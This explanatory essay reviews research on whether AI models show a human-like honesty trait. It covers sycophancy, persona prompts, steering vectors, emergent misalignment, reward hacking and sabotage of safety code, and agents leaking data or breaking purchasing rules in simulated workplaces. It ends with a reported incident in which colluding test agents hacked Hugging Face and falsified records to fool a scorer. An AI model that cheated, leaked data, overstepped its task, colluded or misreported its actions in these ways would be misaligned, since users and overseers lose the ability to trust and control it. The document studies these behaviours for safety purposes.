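Because the human trait fits machines so awkwardly, some researchers have written new definitions of honesty for them. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) call a model honest if it recognises what it does and doesn't know (self-knowledge) and faithfully reports what it knows (self-expression). One test of self-knowledge is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

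The survey's definition counts some failures of ability as dishonesty. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer because it can't tell it is guessing lacks the self-knowledge the definition requires. Under the definition of lying in *The MASK Benchmark*, that model is mistaken but not lying. The survey's definition also covers some flattery, because a model that changes a correct answer to please a user isn't reporting what it knows. It leaves out most cheating, because a model could admit every gap in its knowledge and still tamper with a test.

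Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, treat honesty as something more like a personality trait. In their model, an honest system explains its goals, discloses how it processes data, makes its limits clear (especially legal ones) and doesn't manipulate the user. They tested this in three experiments, in which 395 people rated chatbots on about 90 statements, only some of which were about honesty.

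In the first experiment, 172 people got film recommendations from a chatbot, and their ratings produced no honesty factor. Statements about manipulation and control formed a separate factor, which the researchers named Machiavellianism. The second experiment had only 88 participants and produced no stable factors. In the third, 135 people asked a chatbot whether e-mails were phishing attempts. An honesty factor appeared, but it covered only openness about data and clarity about limits, and its correlation with Machiavellianism was only −.12. Dregger and colleagues left honesty out of the core version of their model.

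Their Machiavellianism factor matches low honesty-humility more closely than their honesty factor matches high honesty-humility. It includes statements that the system lies to the user, flatters the user to force a decision and takes unauthorised actions outside its task. This is a hint that lying, flattery and overreach might occur together in a machine.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings measure users' impressions and each participant saw just one version of a chatbot. The factors may therefore reflect differences between users more than differences between systems. In the phishing experiment, people who readily attribute human qualities to machines gave different Machiavellianism ratings from those who don't, while the chatbot's version had no detectable effect on the ratings. However, the versions differed in how robotic they sounded, and none was designed to be dishonest.

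### Whether lying, flattery and cheating go together

If models have a single honesty trait, those that lie less should also flatter and cheat less. Testing this requires measuring the rates of all three behaviours in the same models.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that some models respond to requests they ought to refuse with convincing but deliberately useless answers. Across nine models, the rate of such answers did not correlate significantly with the rate of lying on the MASK benchmark (r = −.27, p = .49).

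This is only weak evidence against a general trait, because the 95% interval runs from about −.79 to .48 and five of the nine models came from one developer, Alibaba. The fake answers may also serve a decent purpose. An honest person might well give a burglar false directions, so a model that misleads only people with bad intentions needn't be dishonest in other situations.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that sycophancy and untruthfulness correlated at .40 across 8,830 scored responses from Google's Gemini models. However, the same AI judge gave both scores in a single step, so a bad impression on one could easily have affected the other. The correlation also depends on a small minority of responses, because 94% had the lowest possible score for untruthfulness. Finally, the figure comes from comparing individual responses, whereas evidence of a trait would have to come from comparing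 models.

Another approach is to look inside the models. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) examined attention heads in 12 open models. These heads are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Pandey ranked them by how strongly they responded when a user asserted something false, and again by how strongly they distinguished true statements from false ones. Depending on the model, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. The top heads also overlapped, though often less, with those involved when a model lied on instruction.

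In Google's small Gemma 2 2B, switching off the shared heads raised the rate of agreement with users' errors from 28% to 81%. The model's accuracy at judging statements on their own hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads apparently carry a signal that a claim is wrong, which makes the model less likely to agree with it.

However, shared components don't make behaviours rise and fall together. When Meta replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, sycophancy fell about tenfold while the shared heads remained. If the model had a general honesty trait, we would expect lying and cheating to have fallen too, but an overlap in components can't show whether they did.

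The overlap also applies best to factual errors, such as agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. For opinions, Pandey found that many of the same heads were active but produced a nearly unrelated signal. Praising a hopeless business plan is the kind of flattery closest to insincerity in people, and it involves opinion at least as much as fact.

None of these comparisons includes cheating on tasks, although it is the best match for fairness, the facet that best predicts misconduct among human workers. A single honesty-humility trait in models is unproven without evidence that models which lie less also cheat and flatter less. An employer worried about all three would do better to test each separately, on tasks like those the assistant will do.

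## Experiments that change the trait

Even if assistants with lower honesty-humility scores cheated more, the trait might not be the cause. To find out, researchers can change the trait in one model and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Researchers can describe a personality in the prompt, alter the model's internal activations while it runs, or train the model further. Prompting is the easiest method, so it has produced much of the evidence.

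### Honest characters and moral dilemmas

In *Anthropomorphized Alignment of Large Language Models and Its Impact on Moral Judgment*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 to play characters high or low in one HEXACO trait at a time. The character high in honesty-humility had traits such as honesty, fairness, sincerity, modesty and freedom from greed, and the low character lacked them. Each character then faced 60 dilemmas in which it could make the utilitarian choice of sacrificing one person to save several.

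For comparison, 215 people answered the same dilemmas and took a HEXACO questionnaire a day later. The researchers compared the top and bottom 27% of scorers on each trait. In the table, a minus sign means that people high in the trait chose the sacrifice less often, and "n.s." means the difference was not significant.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | ERNIE 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | −1.73 | −2.53 | −1.20 | −0.30 |
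| Agreeableness | −1.51 | −1.38 | −0.86 | +0.51 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.54 | −0.26 | −0.47 | +0.38 |
| Extraversion | +0.79 | +0.62 | n.s. | +0.87 |
| Openness | n.s. | −0.51 | +0.55 | +0.89 |
| Emotionality | +0.47 | −0.52 | +0.81 | n.s. |

Honesty-humility is the only trait with a significant effect in the same direction in all three models and in people. The effect looks four to eight times as large in the models, but these figures exaggerate the contrast. They are values of Cohen's d, here the average difference between the high and low groups divided by the standard deviation of that difference across the 60 dilemmas:

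d = t / √60

For GPT-4, a t statistic of 19.63 gives a d of 2.53. A large d therefore means that the two characters differed consistently across dilemmas, which can happen even when the difference is small. The comparison is also uneven, because the low character had no honesty, while people in the bottom 27% are probably honest much of the time.

People high in agreeableness or conscientiousness were more willing to sacrifice one person, but the models' agreeable and conscientious characters were less willing. The models may have followed a simple rule that good characters don't kill, which would produce the human result for honesty-humility but the opposite of the human result for the other two traits.

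A prompt can also change a model's choices and its self-description by different amounts. The characters' level of honesty-humility clearly affected ERNIE 3.5's choices in the dilemmas but had no significant effect on its questionnaire scores for the trait. The questionnaire result may be due to chance, since there were only 15 sets of answers per level. Han and colleagues found the reverse with an agreeable persona, which changed how models described themselves but hardly changed their sycophancy.

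### Flattery on request

In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour closer to the sincerity facet. Their prompts followed Lee and Ashton's descriptions of high and low scorers almost word for word. They gave these prompts to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, then checked the effect with the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. The high prompts produced scores of at least 4.38 out of 5 on the targeted trait, and the low prompts produced scores of at most 1.69.

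The models then continued 3,014 opening fragments of text about people, occupations, religions and political ideas. A program classified the tone of each continuation. The table shows how many were positive.

| Model | No persona | High honesty-humility | Low honesty-humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5% | 48.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.2% | 51.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.8% | 35.2% | 85.8% |

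The dishonest persona was far more positive because it flattered everything. Averaged over the three models, the share of positive continuations rose from 17% to 87% for metalworking occupations and from 23% to 75% for fascism.

The apparently strong effect of honesty-humility on flattery reflects the wording of the low prompt, which describes a person who flatters others to get what they want. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.5 reword the prompts and got very similar results, but the new version also mentions flattery. The models also flattered when a manipulative person would have nothing to gain, such as by praising metalworkers in general. In one case, GPT-4o mini continued an angry remark about critics by calling the critic a genius and adding that it was sprinkling compliments, which would make the flattery less likely to work.

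Social bias makes a better test because the prompt doesn't mention it. Wang and colleagues used 29,246 multiple-choice questions that leave out the information needed to answer them. A question might mention two people of different ages and ask which one is forgetful, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score they used simplifies to

bias = (stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype) / all questions

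A model that gives eight stereotyped answers and two opposite ones in 100 questions has a bias of 6%. GPT-4o mini's average bias was 0.72% with high honesty-humility, 1.55% with no persona and 2.49% with low honesty-humility. In the same order, Llama's figures were 1.50%, 1.50% and 2.72%, and Qwen's were all close to zero, at −0.17%, −0.07% and −0.39%. Qwen's negative scores mean that it gave slightly more opposite answers than stereotyped ones.

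Of the six honesty-humility personas, only the high persona in GPT-4o mini differed significantly from the model without a persona (p = .028). The researchers made 36 comparisons across all the traits, so chance would produce about two significant results. The evidence for low agreeableness is stronger, since it increased bias significantly in all three models. Prompting for honesty-humility had a very large effect on the behaviour that the prompt named, but a small and uncertain effect on the behaviour that it didn't name.

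### Games with something to gain

People low in honesty-humility exploit others when they can profit from it, so a game with payoffs should be a good test of the trait. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten-round games against simple programs, such as one that always defected and one, called tit-for-tat, that copied its opponent's previous move. The researchers first measured each model's Big Five scores, then put those scores in the prompt and changed one at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness was the main influence on cooperation in all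 three models, and the other traits had little effect.

*How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that no model became clearly exploitative under any of these personalities. The researchers suspect that safety training prevented it. If so, the prompt could change behaviour only within the limits set by that training.

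The most informative condition put a model's own unaltered scores in its prompt. The scores worked as instructions and changed how the models played, whereas repeating them should have changed little if they described how the models already behaved. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with programs that defected or moved at random, and earned less as a result. Without the scores, GPT-5 often defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Against tit-for-tat, this earns 32 points (9 × 3 + 5), compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. With its scores in the prompt, including 4.27 for agreeableness, GPT-5 cooperated almost every time with tit-for-tat and the other cooperative programs.

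The experiment can't isolate honesty-humility because Big Five agreeableness overlaps with two traits that the HEXACO model separates. HEXACO puts reluctance to exploit a partner under honesty-humility and reluctance to retaliate under agreeableness.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, came closer with the "dark factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense, which overlaps heavily with low honesty-humility. They tested 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters in the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split €40, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep €32 and offer €8.

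The prompts described five levels of selfishness, from someone who puts fairness before gain to someone who ruthlessly harms others for profit. The share of fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. The odds of a fair offer therefore fell from about 10 to about 0.2, a factor of 49 over four steps. If the steps were equal, each would multiply the odds by 0.38. Among people, each extra point on the dark factor multiplied the odds by 0.51, so the models' offers varied more with the description than people's offers vary with personality.

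As responders, however, the models accepted the unfair offer about 80% of the time at every level. A selfish character has reason to accept, since €8 is better than nothing, but it's more surprising that the fair-minded characters didn't reject the offer more often. The personality prompts changed how the models justified their decisions, including how they talked about fairness, but barely changed how often they accepted the offer.

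Other behaviour can move in the opposite direction from people's. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors in an LLM-Based Social Particle Swarm*, a 2026 simulation, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with neurotic personas switched strategies slightly less often, whereas neurotic people switch more often.

### Carelessness and truthfulness

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) examined whether personality prompts affect models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and safety. The prompts were strings of Big Five adjectives, each preceded by "extremely", and the models included GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick.

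Low conscientiousness had the largest effect. These three models' scores fell by 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tests, and they also did much worse on general knowledge. But the prompt described someone extremely careless, negligent and lazy, and a model playing that character convincingly should get answers wrong.

The result for high extraversion is more interesting because the trait's description doesn't call for false answers. Prompting for it reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for Llama 4 and 9.4 for Llama 3, with little effect on general knowledge. But prompting for medium agreeableness raised Llama 4's accuracy on the same test by 9.2 points, so changes of this size may depend on details of the wording as much as on the trait. Fitz and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can cause large swings in performance.

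The traits also didn't combine as expected. A prompt for low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on everyday moral questions by 26.4 points, but its accuracy on general knowledge by less than 3. A prompt for low conscientiousness alone had lowered general knowledge accuracy far more. If that prompt had simply made the model less conscientious, adding low agreeableness and high neuroticism should not have reversed most of the drop.

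### Obeying an instruction

A simple objection applies to all these experiments. If a researcher tells a model to be dishonest and it then lies, it may only be following the instruction, without any change in its underlying honesty.

The prompts described the flattery seen in Wang and colleagues' experiment and the selfish offers seen in Ferraz and colleagues' game, so obedience is enough to explain both. These results still matter to an employer, because whoever writes an assistant's system prompt can make it less honest. But they don't explain why one assistant would cheat more than another when nobody has asked it to.

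The objection is weaker when a prompt changes behaviour it doesn't mention. Li and colleagues' prompts didn't mention killing, so literal obedience can't explain their results. The model could still be obeying in a looser sense, if it infers what a dishonest character would do and does it. To rule that out, researchers need to change the trait without describing it in the prompt.

### Adding a direction inside the model

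A language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. They run the model on many prompts that bring out the trait and many that bring out its opposite, average the activations in each group at one layer, and subtract:

v = average(high) − average(low)

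The result, v, is a direction. As the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

If a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for honest text and (1, 2) for dishonest text, the honesty direction would be the difference, (2, −1). With α set at 0.5, the researchers would add 1 to the first number and subtract 0.5 from the second. A negative α would push the model towards dishonesty. Real models have thousands of numbers per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

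In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built such directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits including "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They used the small open models Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the sycophancy vector to a model's activations made the model more sycophantic, even when the prompt didn't ask for flattery. Models whose activations moved further along a vector during additional training usually showed more of the corresponding trait, with correlations between .76 and .97.

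This is better evidence than a persona prompt can provide, because the same internal pattern appears both when researchers ask for a trait and when training produces it by accident. It doesn't fully remove the objection, because Chen and colleagues computed the vectors from answers that models gave when instructed to show or avoid the trait, so a vector may partly represent playing a character. They also didn't study honesty-humility, and a vector that increases sycophancy doesn't show that sycophancy is part of a broader trait.

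In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) suggest that sycophancy is a sum of several HEXACO directions. One proposed combination adds social self-esteem and patience and subtracts modesty, which would produce a tactful flatterer who wants to be admired. Another adds flexibility and liveliness and subtracts fairness.

They have not yet tested whether these recipes produce sycophancy. So far, they have computed one direction for each of the six traits and one for sycophancy, using 200 pairs of contrasting texts for each, in four Llama and Qwen models with at most 3 billion parameters. They then compared the directions by their cosine similarity:

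cos(v, s) = (v · s) / (|v| |s|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility. This reverses the human pattern, in which insincere people flatter. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty may make a model more deferential. Alternatively, their honest and sycophantic texts may both have been more polite than their opposites. The researchers plan to vary the style of the texts, which would help to settle this.

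Even a high similarity would not show that one trait causes the other. To test that, researchers would have to add the honesty-humility direction and count how often the model flatters, lies and cheats. The Prisoner's Dilemma could provide one of these measures. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), an agent altered by the same method announces its next move before making it, so researchers could count how often it breaks its word. That count would be a much closer measure of honesty than cooperation alone.

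### Training a character

Further training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain when the prompt contains no persona. Developers use such training to shape a model's traits deliberately, and call this character training. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic describes a method in which the model writes several answers to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a list of desired traits. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

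Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a version for open models in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small models to have each of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a caring one and a malevolent one. The trained characters held up better than characters produced by prompts or by added directions under attempts to make the model drop them. That counts against the idea that the model is simply obeying, because a model that was only following instructions should drop the character when the instructions change.

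Character training can have unintended effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

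Nobody had trained these models to give wrong answers, so the change spread to behaviour outside the training target. Warmth made the models less truthful, unlike the pattern in humans, where agreeable people tend to score slightly higher on honesty-humility. A company that trains its assistant to be friendlier can't assume that the assistant will stay as honest or become more so.

### When one bad habit spreads

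Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure computer code without warning them, then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

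As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become harmful in general, so the insecure code alone can't explain the spread. The harmful behavior spread because the first copy had learned to act like an assistant that would secretly give such code to someone who trusted it.

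Teaching a model to cheat can also make it misbehave in other ways, and cheating is closer to what the fairness facet covers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it showed other misbehavior, such as trying to sabotage code for a safety research project in 12% of the cases where they asked it to work on that code.

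The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that said cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. Similarly, bluffing in poker doesn't suggest that a person steals from their employer, because the rules allow bluffing.

### A trait or a stereotype

Emergent misalignment shows that some bad behaviours are connected inside a model. They could all come from something like low honesty-humility, a willingness to exploit others that appears in many situations. They could also come from a villain stereotype, learned from stories and online arguments, that the model adopts once its training suggests it is playing a villain.

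The range of the harmful answers favours the stereotype, because they include calls for the enslavement of humanity, which even people low in honesty-humility don't usually make. Researchers at OpenAI reported more direct support in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity that became stronger in models with emergent misalignment. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an aligned model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better.

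A stereotype could still predict behavior as a trait does. If an assistant that rigs tests is also more likely to lie, an employer has good reason to distrust it, wherever the link comes from. But the link may not help anyone choose between ordinary assistants, because the differences between them may have nothing to do with the stereotype of a villain.

The HEXACO findings in people suggest a way to separate the two explanations. In the experiments with dice and coins, greed and immodesty were linked to cheating, but low agreeableness had no notable link to it. A researcher could therefore give a model one of two personas. The first loves luxury and expects special treatment, and the second is stubborn and quick to anger. Neither description would mention lying, cheating or flattery. The model would then do a programming task with a test it could rig.

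Suppose the model rigs the test in 10% of attempts without a persona. If the rate rises to 30% with the greedy persona but stays near 10% with the angry one, the model links greed to cheating as people do. If it rises to 30% with both, the model is probably playing a generally bad character. Li and colleagues' dilemmas are the closest comparison so far, and in them the models treated low honesty-humility and low agreeableness alike, although people did not.

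A model given a greedy persona might still cheat because it has inferred what greedy characters do. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with no persona in the prompt, using one copy of the model trained only on examples of greed and boasting and another trained only on examples of bad temper. If only the first copy cheated more, neither obedience nor a general stereotype of bad characters would easily explain the result.

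## Misconduct by AI agents given workplace tasks

Human workers low in honesty-humility tend to engage in more workplace deviance. The same link could hold for AI agents only if models differ in some lasting way that predicts how often they misbehave at work. Researchers have begun to put agents in simulated offices, vary the pressure on them and count how often they break rules. The results give some idea of how much misconduct depends on a model's disposition and how much on its situation.

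### Workplace deviance adapted for agents

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adapts three of the five kinds of misconduct in the CWB-Checklist, the list of acts that human workers report about themselves. It leaves out withdrawal, such as lateness, because agents keep no working hours, and abuse of other people, because the study covers only harm to the organisation.

| In people | In agents | What counts |
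|---|---|---|
| Theft | Unauthorised disclosure | Protected information reaches someone who isn't entitled to it |
| Sabotage | Destructive operations | The agent completes a high-impact action, such as moving money or changing live data |
| Production deviance | Production deviation | The agent appears to comply but delivers poor or unfinished work without a good reason |

In people, only voluntary acts count as deviance. The *Workerville* scores for disclosure and destructive operations, however, depend only on what the agent did, so an agent tricked into leaking a file scores the same as one that leaks it knowingly.

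Each of the 210 tasks can be done in a safe or risky way. In one, the agent handles data on job applicants. It should remove personal details and get approval before sharing anything, but an outside company demands the full file before a deadline.

Luo et al. varied the agent's supervisor, its colleagues (other AI agents) and its long-term memory. Each could be protective, neutral or adverse. For example, protective colleagues warned against shortcuts, while an adverse memory contained resentment or stories of teams that acted first and sought approval later. The researchers used 16 of the 27 possible combinations.

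Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once under each of the 16 conditions. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, judged the records. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 95–98% of test cases, depending on the outcome.

Agents disclosed protected information in 16.5% of episodes with no adverse influence, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with all three. The other two outcomes showed the same rise and fall.

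When only one influence was adverse, disclosure rose to 51.7% if it was the supervisor, 40.9% if it was the memory and 23.4% if it was colleagues. Colleagues had more effect on destructive operations, which occurred in 4.5% of episodes when colleagues were protective and 52.0% when they were adverse.

Luo and colleagues suggest that once adverse messages dominate, another one adds little pressure and may conflict with the rest. Unanimous urging might also lead a model to treat the shortcut as suspect. The researchers didn't test either explanation, but the fall itself looks reliable. It appeared in five of the six models for each outcome, and it remained when they compared the same models on the same tasks.

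### When protective colleagues made matters worse

In *Workerville*, a supportive boss and sensible colleagues made an agent with an adverse memory behave worse, although one would expect them to calm a resentful employee.

| Added to an adverse memory | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.9% |
| Supportive supervisor | 45.5% |
| Protective colleagues | 59.6% |
| Both | 55.5% |

Most of the increase seems to come from the colleagues. But when the agent's memory was neutral, protective colleagues cut disclosure to 2.4%, so their advice wasn't harmful in itself. They also reduced disclosure slightly, by 6.3 percentage points, when the supervisor was adverse.

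Luo and colleagues say that human explanations of misconduct, such as a sense of injustice, can't account for this result, and they don't offer another explanation. When they compared the same tasks with and without both protective influences, disclosure rose by 9.5 points and production deviation by 16.2. However, the disclosure comparison includes only 768 of the 1,092 possible pairs of episodes, and the missing pairs may differ from those included.

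### The model or its circumstances

Under neutral conditions, the share of episodes with at least one kind of misconduct ranged from 12.9% for Tencent's HY-3 to 33.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of 20.9 points. When both the supervisor and the colleagues were adverse, the average for the six models rose by 40.6 points, from 26.7% to 67.3%. On these figures, working conditions affected the misconduct rate about twice as much as the choice of model.

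That ratio depends on which pressures and models the researchers chose. Milder pressure would have had less effect, and a wider range of models would have shown larger differences. The models also differed more under pressure. With an adverse supervisor and an adverse memory, GPT-5.2 misbehaved in 79.0% of episodes and HY-3 in 28.6%. Without pressure, GPT-5.2 misbehaved in 30.0%, slightly more often than HY-3 did under heavy pressure.

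If these differences reflect disposition, the models should rank in roughly the same order when circumstances change. The next table compares neutral conditions with a condition that had an adverse supervisor and protective colleagues.

| Model | Neutral | Adverse supervisor, protective colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 60.7% |
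| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 25.2% | 49.3% |
| HY-3 | 12.9% | 23.3% |

A rank correlation measures how well the order holds. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/210, or about .66. This suggests the order may be stable, but with only six models the correlation would have to reach about .89 to be statistically significant. Without HY-3, the correlation drops to .40.

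Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't show which trait caused it, because Luo and colleagues measured no traits. Compared with the others, HY-3 might be more honest, more cautious or less inclined to do what people ask.

### Obedience in the office

The adverse supervisor also asks for the forbidden act, such as disclosing restricted material or going ahead without approval. An agent that complies may only be following instructions. The same objection weakens the experiments with persona prompts. Adverse colleagues have no authority over the agent, but they urge it to do the same things.

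Luo and colleagues compare the supervisor's effect with that of abusive supervision in people. But an employee who steals from an abusive boss acts against the boss's wishes, whereas an agent that leaks a file at its supervisor's request is obeying. A better test would use a supervisor who insults the agent but asks for nothing improper, so that obedience couldn't explain any rise in misconduct.

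Some of the conduct looks dishonest. In one run with adverse colleagues, Qwen 3.5 Plus sent protected material outside the organisation five times while claiming in its messages that it was preserving the controls. It handled the same task properly when its colleagues were protective.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure from the wording of a prompt, such as an urgent command, from pressure that builds up during a task as following the rules takes more time or resources, or becomes impossible. This distinction could help to separate obedience from disposition, since an agent that breaks a rule because the permitted route has failed isn't obeying a request to break it.

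An experiment can also drop the order and have someone merely disagree with the agent. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a superior, a colleague or a client challenges an agent's audit judgement without giving new evidence. The paper argues that an agent has nothing to gain or lose, so it can yield only because it treats the challenge as information. Agents have no pay or promotion at stake, but training may have rewarded agreement, so an agent could give in without being persuaded.

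### A costly rule

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant with instructions to keep costs down. A state environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

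Mentioning a small fine often made models less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt required certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. Obeying the rule costs an extra $2,400, while the expected cost of breaking it is

probability of a fine × $2,400

which is lower unless the fine is certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study in which day-care centres began to fine parents for late pickups, and more parents came late.

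If a single trait such as fairness explained compliance, a model that keeps complying under one kind of pressure should usually keep complying under others. The most compliant models did so under both softer wording and small fines. Among less compliant models, the ranking depended on the prompt. When the prompt included a command and a small fine, GLM 4.7 Flash complied more often than Gemini 3 Flash (62% against 34%). When it only mentioned the regulation, with no fine, GLM complied less often (19% against 40%). These percentages are imprecise because each comes from at most 25 attempts.

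Okamoto and colleagues report that a model's results in the basic tests predicted its behaviour under the pressures applied in later tests. This is some evidence that the behaviour reflects a disposition. But the later tests involved the same purchase of printer toner, so they give little evidence of whether the model would also lie or leak data.

Circumstances could still outweigh the differences between models. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. When an employee cited an urgent deadline and the prompt mentioned a small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of the user's request restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

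The models usually broke the rule openly, mentioning the regulation in their explanations in 96% of 6,743 violations. Okamoto and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent, made an illegal trade under pressure from its manager and then hid its reasons. More compliant models were not necessarily more open about their violations. Two of the four most compliant, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, had the highest rates of violations that never mentioned the rule.

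Any savings went to the company, so the purchasing assistant was more like a loyal employee who skirts the law for the firm than a person low in honesty-humility.

### Screening an agent like a job applicant

Organisations use personnel security to decide which people to trust with money and secrets. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) proposes adapting its methods to AI. The paper defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argues that the definition also works for an AI system.

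Personnel security combines checks before hiring with monitoring afterwards. Martin and Mercer suggest that a model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, could serve as the model's CV. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, similar to criminal records.

Martin and Mercer are more doubtful about personality screening. In people, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism go with a slightly higher risk of insider misconduct. For models, Martin and Mercer call the results so far "patchy" and the concept of personality "somewhat dubious", because instructions and prompts largely shape what a model does. However, they accept that models have distinctive characteristics, and think some of these might predict harmful behaviour.

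The purchasing experiment somewhat supports that idea, since the models differed by 46 points under identical conditions. But Okamoto and colleagues had to observe the models doing the job to learn which would comply, because neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of the models' training predicted it.

Even a realistic trial before deployment isn't enough. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turn against their employer after joining. An AI system can also change after deployment, for instance when someone edits its prompts or it takes in new data. In *Workerville*, an adverse memory alone more than doubled the same model's disclosure rate.

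### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

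Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the test, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

The agents' written reasoning indicates that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the attack to help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

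Greed describes this behavior poorly. The agents weren't seeking money, luxury or status, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The agents that recruited these volunteers often chose ones with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so the sacrifice was sometimes small. Even so, people who exploit others for personal gain don't usually make such sacrifices.

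Dishonesty fits the agents' behavior better. They tried to cheat on a test and looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, which in a person would suggest low fairness. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained falsified entries, though the falsifications it found were small trials. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

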